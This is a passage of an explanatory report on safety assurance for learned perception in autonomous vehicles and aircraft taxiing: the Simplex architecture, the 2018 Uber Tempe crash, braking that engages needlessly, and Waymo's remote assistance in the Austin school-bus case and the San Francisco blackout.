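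Scarbro and Mangal consider the result without memory much less attractive, but that depends on how bad it is to get stuck. The memoryless shield avoids 17 violations per 100 runs but causes 70 more stuck runs, so it has the lower expected loss whenever the loss from a stuck run is less than about a quarter of the loss from a violation. With the earlier invented losses of 100 for a wrong action and 5 for a fallback, its expected loss is much lower. That is a good argument for stopping the aircraft, though a system that never finishes a run is useless for taxiing.

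### Switching to a simpler controller

Both the abort and the stuck state need something to take over. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, also called run-time assurance, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. For a taxiing aircraft, the safe controller might only brake.

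*Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor has to hand over to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. *Certified Control* defines the recovery region as the states from which the safe controller can always succeed. This region is smaller than the region of safe states. An aircraft 7.9 metres from the centreline is within TaxiNet's limit, but if it is moving outwards, it may already be too late to brake. The monitor must therefore switch if the aircraft could leave the recovery region before the next check.

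Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, the speed in *SAVER*, heading 10 degrees off towards the edge. Assume also that the camera takes ten pictures a second and the aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Ten failed checks take one second, during which the aircraft drifts 0.9 metres sideways. Braking in a straight line adds another 1.1 metres. The failures would have to begin when the aircraft is no more than 6 metres from the centreline.

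*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers taxiing at 25 knots, about 13 metres per second, on a wet runway at dusk with the centreline hard to see. The same calculation now gives a sideways drift of 9.4 metres, so even an aircraft that started on the centreline would cross the 8-metre limit before it stopped. To prevent this, the monitor would have to allow fewer repeated readings or switch to the safe controller at a smaller heading error, or the safe controller would have to steer as well as brake.

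These calculations also require the aircraft's position. If the monitor takes it from TaxiNet, and TaxiNet keeps wrongly outputting "centre", both the monitor and the controller will use the wrong position. The monitor needs a source that does not share the camera's errors, perhaps satellite positioning if it is accurate enough. The safe controller also needs a way to steer without the camera, or it can only brake. Braking can be dangerous on an active runway, and a fallback can do direct harm, as it did in the Cruise crash of 2023.

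Some designs compute the recovery region during operation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) treats the switching rule as the main difficulty and computes every state a vehicle could reach within a short time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, went further and replaced the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time. They showed that, with these checks, neural networks could prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

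The test for returning control should be stricter than the test for taking it away. In the low-sun example, 5% of checks still pass, so a rule that returns control after one pass would do so after about 20 readings, or two seconds, while the sun is still in the camera. Control could then switch back and forth while the problem continues. A safer rule would require a long series of passes and a position well inside the recovery region, or leave the decision to the pilot. The 2023 taxiing model doesn't need a rule for returning control because an abort is final.

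Aviation standards have begun to include this approach. The standards organisation ASTM International publishes F3269-21, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. The same paper considers run-time assurance the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove the necessary properties of neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the complex controller need not be thoroughly verified if the monitor, the switching logic and the backup are. For TaxiNet, someone would still have to show that the monitor detects a dangerous position in time, including in conditions where the camera fails.

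### Acting on the riskiest reading

An alternative is to keep driving but correct the state estimate the controller uses. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. A second network takes the perceived distances and angle and returns a set of states the car might be in. The controller then acts on the riskiest one. If the perceived gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres, and the set runs from 18 to 34, the car drives as if the gap were 18.

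The researchers tested each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 drives. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the camera-based system, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%. The successful drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car was not just crawling or stopping.

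Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe as long as the set contains the true state, which it did 91.2% of the time in separate test data. They attribute all 12 failures to sets that omitted the true state. One controller had nine of the failures and another had three, while the third stayed safe in all 15 of its bad-weather drives. All three used the same cameras and correction method, so the outcome evidently depended a great deal on how each controller used the result.

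Correction has an advantage where stopping is dangerous or other traffic is close behind. But it gives no warning when the set is wrong, so the car can keep driving as normal on a false estimate. A designer could combine the two approaches by correcting the estimate when the set is narrow and switching to a safe controller when it is wide. This would still not catch a narrow set that doesn't contain the true value.

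The proof also assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This holds for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 18 metres is also safe at 34 metres. The assumption is harder to meet for steering, because a right turn that keeps an aircraft near the left edge on the taxiway would send one near the right edge off it. TaxiNet rarely misclassifies one side as the other, but it often outputs "centre" for an aircraft near either edge, so the set for that output could include both edges. No single steering command would then be safe for every position in the set, and the system would again need to slow down or stop.

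## Uber, 2018: a changing label and a one-second hold on braking

A car keeps moving while its software checks a hazard, unlike the aircraft in the taxiing model, which stands still while the system takes another reading. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car travelled about 19 metres while its software delayed braking to check whether a hazard was real. A fifth of a second after the delay ended, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

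The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself using a system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's logs from Uber and reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

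The woman was crossing from the central reservation, on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about the speed limit of 45 mph, or 72 km/h. The road was dry and had street lighting.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path | The system's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | Drive on; object not in the car's path |
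| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Static | Drive on |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static | Drive on |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drive on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | Slow down for a right turn at the next junction |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static | No change |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No change |
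| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Steer round the object to the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering round is no longer possible; the hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | The hold ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown is due to start |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | The operator takes the wheel and the system disengages |

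The software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. Its label for her changed at least seven times in the 4.4 seconds between when it first detected her and when it detected an emergency, and none of its plans in that time slowed the car for her. The car slowed from 72 to 65 km/h because of a planned right turn.

### How a new label erased her movement

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if the label stayed "pedestrian".

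Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay still and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

The effect is clearest between 4.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact. When the system had just labeled the object a "vehicle" and had no history for it, it treated the object as static in a lane to the left. When the label lasted for another reading, the system predicted that the object would drive along that lane. Then the label changed and the process started again. Both predictions placed the pedestrian outside the car's path.

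Judging by the lane widths, she moved about 9 metres sideways between the first detection and the impact, at roughly 1.6 metres per second. Her positions over a second or two would have shown something crossing the lanes, whatever its label. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system predicted that she would stay still and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

The label was unstable for much of the approach by the frame-agreement measure described earlier. The logs contain every change, so the NTSB could reconstruct them, but the software didn't treat the changes as a reason for caution. Instead, they made the situation look less dangerous, because the software usually predicted that an object without a history would stay still.

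A gate on label stability could have slowed the car instead. The label began to alternate 3.8 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 72 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 3.5 m/s², half the system's limit, would have stopped it in about 64 metres, even if the braking had built up gradually. But this calculation covers only one crash. If parked bicycles, bushes and road signs also produced alternating labels, the same rule would have made the car slow down constantly.

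### One second without braking

Uber designed the software to avoid abrupt manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision required braking above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back the braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber called this action suppression.

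If the danger remained after that second and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, Uber used the hold because it was concerned that the system, still in development, would detect hazards that did not exist and make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

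The hold depended on how hard the car had to brake, not on how reliable the label was. Both a false detection and a child running out from between parked cars can appear suddenly and require hard braking. The hold therefore delayed braking when a real hazard left the least time for it.

The hold used up most of the distance between the car and the woman. The car was about 22 metres from her when the hold began and covered about 19 metres during it, slowing from 43.2 to 40.5 mph (an average of about 18.7 metres per second). Waiting can help when a danger may pass by itself, as with some heart rhythms that a defibrillator would otherwise shock, but here it left the car much less room to stop.

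The delay also made the option of braking within the limits almost useless. Suppose the car must brake at 7 m/s² to stop just short of a fixed obstacle. At 19.3 metres per second, the car's speed when the hold began, the obstacle is about 27 metres away. After one more second at the same speed, it is only about 7 metres away, and stopping would need about 25 m/s², nearly three times what the car's tyres could provide on that road. Braking within the limits could then prevent a collision only if the object had moved or the first estimate had been wrong.

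Removing the hold alone would not have slowed the car much before impact in Tempe. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², and the car was 1.2 seconds from impact. A calculation from the logged speeds suggests that it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, instead of 63. Even if braking had reached the tyres' limit instantly, the car would have needed about 21 of the remaining 22 metres to stop. The system had lost far more time before the emergency, when it failed to predict that she was crossing.

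### The operator got no alert

Uber relied on the operator to tell a real emergency from a false alarm and take control if a collision was imminent. She had to watch the road and keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. The hold gave her one second to take control, but the system did not alert her until it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. In effect, the design depended on her confirmation without requesting it, and its default was to keep driving.

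The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and a camera in the car recorded her looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. An alert at the start of the hold would probably have come too late, since she took about a second to act after she looked up. An alert when the label began to alternate would have given her nearly four seconds, which is still less time than UN Regulation No. 157 allows a driver to take over.

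The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a person at the edge of the road from 194 metres away.

The NTSB attributes the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

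### Volvo's own braking was off

The production Volvo had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. When the driver did not respond, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path, so braking can prevent a collision even when the car cannot stop in time.

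The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the test car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

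### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second hold, first shortening it in steps while checking the effects. The system could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent, and its jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³. The system also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Volvo's braking stayed on, after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and the two companies agreed which system would have priority in each situation.

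Uber put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash with the newer software, the system recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before that impact. Constant braking at 2.3 m/s² is enough to stop from that distance, so the car would not have needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software included other improvements, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

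The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. The NTSB criticized the hold itself less than its combination with the rule against braking to reduce an impact. It accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a developing system, where false alarms are expected, but found that the braking design as a whole made testing on public roads riskier.

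### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold, but this is weak evidence about faster roads because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop in about 9 metres from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 72 km/h, so it needs emergency braking less often.

The concern about needless braking had some basis in the fleet's record. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Some of the Uber cars may have been braking needlessly, but others may have been waiting in traffic, and the count does not separate the two.

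Chow's reasoning shows how much doubt should be acceptable. If failing to brake for a real person is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary emergency stop (an invented figure), braking is the better choice whenever the hazard has more than about a 2% chance of being real. That rule favours braking for most doubtful objects. But real emergencies are rare, and a poor detector could easily produce more than 50 false alarms for each real emergency, which would put the chance that any given alarm is real below 2%.

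The harm varies widely in production vehicles. In July 2026, the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an inquiry into unexpected slowing in about 695,000 Teslas (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by then, and NHTSA found no significant risk of rear-end collisions (Mint, *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles*, 2026).

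The Tesla case offers little evidence about emergency braking, however. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cars were slowing under cruise control and other driver-assistance features, typically by 10 to 20 mph and without stopping. It also reports that complaints rose after publicity about an earlier recall, so the number of complaints is a rough measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily.

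Needless emergency braking in heavy trucks appears more dangerous. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023, and it was still open in November 2026. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, cites several hundred reports of false activations, including 24 involving a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* adds that some trucks stopped completely in their lane, and that drivers blame shadows from overpasses and guardrails on bends.

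A stability score would miss some of these errors. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their software could treat the radar as being farther left than it was. A slow vehicle in the next lane could then seem to be directly ahead. This error is constant, so the false hazard could look the same in every reading. Land Line reports no injuries, and Paccar estimates that 0.1% of the recalled trucks have the defect.

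### How US rules test for false activations

The standard NHTSA issued in 2024 for cars and light trucks tests for both missed hazards and needless braking. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph, the speed limit at the Tempe crash site.

The standard has two false-activation tests, both of situations where hard braking is unwarranted. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the versions in the proposal. In one, the car drives towards a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes as outside its path.

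Two fixed scenes can reveal that a detector is crude, but they can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. To use invented figures again, if a car model brakes needlessly once every 50,000 kilometres, a few short test runs would almost certainly miss it, yet a million of these cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would make 300,000 needless stops annually. The scenes also don't test what happens when the label of a real object keeps changing.

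Records from cars in use would give a better estimate if they include the sensor data. The 2024 rule, published on GovInfo, discusses data storage as an alternative to the false-activation tests.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It also asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

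## Waymo, 2025–2026: asking a remote person to confirm

Uber's test car relied on the person in the driver's seat but gave her no usable warning. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to an agent in an office, possibly on another continent. This is called remote assistance, because the agent only gives advice and the car still controls its own driving. It failed publicly twice within a month. In San Francisco in December 2025, questions arrived faster than agents could answer them. In Austin in January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it.

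### From the car to the agent and back

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote agents. The published replies include letters from Waymo, the robotaxi company Zoox, and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

According to Waymo's letter, the software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent supplies information or suggests a path, then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. Nobody watches a particular car between requests. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

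The car may slow down or stop while it waits for a reply, and it keeps sensing its surroundings. Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. In effect, the gate repeats the reading while it asks a person, and uses whichever answer settles the question first.

An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not intend remote advice for that purpose. The software can also reject advice. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

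Waymo has not published the score or rule that triggers a question. It could be a confidence threshold, a stability score or a list of situations that always need a check. According to the letter, cars also send requests as an extra precaution when the software could confidently proceed, so at least some questions don't depend on low confidence.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though some of the cars are always parked or charging. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. These figures exclude the time a request spends in a queue and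 the time the agent needs to look at it.

Waymo treats several other figures as trade secrets: how often cars send requests, how often the advice changes a car's plan, the ratio of agents to vehicles, and any crashes or near misses that remote assistance contributed to. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to say how often their agents intervene.

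The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often the cars send requests. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents who never pause can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The real rate could be a small fraction of that.

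Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car and audits the logs regularly. It measures agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until retrained. The standards company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance. But Waymo does not publish its agents' error rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much a confirmation is worth.

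### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has no central barrier, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

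An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo car on the right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

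The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause or issued the safety recommendations it intends to make. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report in 2027 or early 2028, 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. The NTSB has since begun looking into another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

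The preliminary findings include the wording of the question but not the pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked or how confident the car's software was. The wording is a weakness because it combines two questions. "No" is the right answer for both a city bus and a school bus with its lights off, and an agent who cannot make out any signals might also answer "no". Separate answers for "stop arm out", "stop arm folded" and "cannot tell" would make the car less likely to drive on because the agent had a poor view.

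Two other things may have influenced the agent's answer, though there is no evidence yet for either. Four cars had driven past the bus before the agent replied, which could have made the bus look inactive. Agents may also come to expect "No" to be right if most questions of this kind concern buses that are not loading.

The car could wait for an answer. It had already stopped, and a bus normally folds its stop arms once the children are aboard, so the uncertainty would soon have ended. If the agent had not replied, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, which was the right thing to do.

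### How much one answer should count

A calculation with invented figures shows how little one "No" can establish when the car has good evidence to the contrary. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the bus is loading. Bayes' rule then combines the software's own probability with the agent's answer:

| Software's probability that the bus is loading | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
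|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

If the software was 99% sure that the bus was loading and an agent with 98% accuracy says it isn't, the bus is still probably loading. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability that the bus is loading is below about 1%. One "No" does not bring the probability that low, even when the software is undecided. Two do in the first two rows, but only if the agents' errors are independent. Two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

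Nobody outside Waymo and the investigation knows what probability the software assigned to a loading bus in Austin. The car may have stopped because that probability was close to 100%, or because it was low but stopping was the cautious choice. In the second case, a single "No" could have been enough to bring it below the 1% limit. If it had been 10%, for example, one "No" would have lowered it to about 0.2%.

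A simpler policy is to let one answer stop a moving car but require more than one to release a car that has stopped for a school bus. The additional answer could come from a second agent or from the car's own sensors detecting that the bus's arms have folded. Some cars would then wait for a minute or two behind a bus that was never loading. That delay matters little for one car, but many cars in a fleet waiting at once can do real harm, as happened in San Francisco. The policy also avoids relying on correct answers, which some guarantees for robots that ask for help assume.

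### Advice the software could not check

Every company told Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, because the car followed an answer that led it to break the law.

The objection is sound for this kind of advice. The software's ability to reject an agent's advice protects against unsafe manoeuvres much better than against wrong labels. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the software can reject it because the sensors detect the cyclist. But when an agent answers a question about a label, the only evidence against the answer is the classification that was already in doubt. If confidence in that classification were high enough to overrule the agent, the software would have had little reason to send the question.

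In the report, Markey also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the error. Waymo requires its agents to hold a driving licence, and this agent was in Michigan, so the licence was probably American. The median delay from the American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. Moving every agent to the United States might have other benefits, but it would not have prevented this error.

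### Other school buses, and a fix that did not end the problem

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, with no collisions. The company installed a software correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks before the January event.

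In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The recall concerned cars that pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, as happened on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so the number that involved an agent's answer is not yet known. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

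Waymo's chief safety officer also defended the company's overall record, telling CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, more safely than human drivers do. He said human drivers commit more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district, but Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's violation rate is perhaps ten times the human rate. Total violations can't show who is safer, because human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus in the same places.

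The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that companies need stated criteria for when to stop operating cars that are known to break a traffic law. He suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. He also notes that so many of the reports come from Austin because the district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Waymo logs every remote exchange, but video from a bus, and then a federal investigation, brought this one to light.

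### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases the software first requested a remote human agent's confirmation that it was safe to proceed.

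Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. Some signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

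At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stalls and said its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stalls three weeks later. City officials added their own figures at a hearing on 2 March, which SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised.

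| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm | Waymo |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Waymo |
| At least 63 | Manual retrievals of cars | SFCTA |
| At least 3 | Cars that directly hindered emergency services | SFCTA |

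The 829 robotaxis in the area stopped 1,593 times, almost twice each on average. SFCTA's summary mistakes these stops for vehicles when it describes the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo states that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that did not. This matches the number of retrievals.

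The figure of 1,593 is only a rough measure of how badly the confirmation requests failed, because it includes stops with other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. It also does not show how long the stops lasted. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. First responders had to move at least two of the cars. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response.

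### When questions outrun the agents

Such a system can become overloaded suddenly. In an invented example, 20 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 40 requests a minute. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and handling times vary a good deal, gives an average wait of about one second at 30 requests a minute and about 23 seconds at 38. Above 40, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

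At 60 requests a minute, the queue gains 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait

300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes.

The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to 30 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only ten a minute and need another half hour to clear it. If each car has only one question open at a time, the backlog cannot exceed the number of cars, but at that limit the whole fleet is waiting.

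On an ordinary day, cars need confirmation at different times. A fleet of 800 cars that each send a question every 40 minutes produces 20 a minute, half of what the 20 agents can handle. If a blackout makes each car send one about every 13 minutes, the rate rises to about 60 a minute, more than they can handle. Each car still sends questions only occasionally, but one cause has affected all of them together, as low sun affected successive pictures in the taxiing example. Staffing based on an average day does not account for such shared causes.

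Stationary cars can make the queue worse by blocking one another. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. If the first car in such a line has the last request in the queue, the other four stay blocked even after their requests are answered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. He was speculating, before Waymo confirmed that there had been a backlog. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a triage system for operational problems.

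Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would leave most of them with little to do the rest of the time. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it instead monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works best if the company acts early, because a car already in a dark district has to cross more dark intersections to get back, unless it can park where it is.

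### What the car does while nobody answers

The queue did so much harm because Waymo's cars wait by default until an agent deals with the request, which Waymo explains is meant to keep them from entering an intersection inappropriately. In Austin, this default would have kept the car safely behind the stop line of a school bus, but at a busy intersection it blocks traffic, and the harm grows with every minute and every additional car. Chow's rule treats the harm of declining to act as fixed. Here it depends on how many other cars are also declining, so a threshold that suits one car can be much too strict for several hundred.

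Aurora sets a different default. If nobody responds to a truck's request, the software carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo has a similar fallback for a lost connection. According to the company's letter, a car that loses contact with the agents can drive on to find a suitable place to pull over, whereas a car with a good connection but no free agent stayed at the intersection. With a time limit on the confirmation request, the connected car could also have pulled over when the limit expired or, if the intersection was clear enough, proceeded as at a four-way stop.

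Smith thinks this also matters for how regulators classify the cars. On SAE International's scale, a level 4 vehicle can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle depends on a person to take over. Waymo describes its system as level 4. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better description if a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### Telling the cars about the outage

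Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests at dark signals. An internal alert also goes off when these requests suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner.

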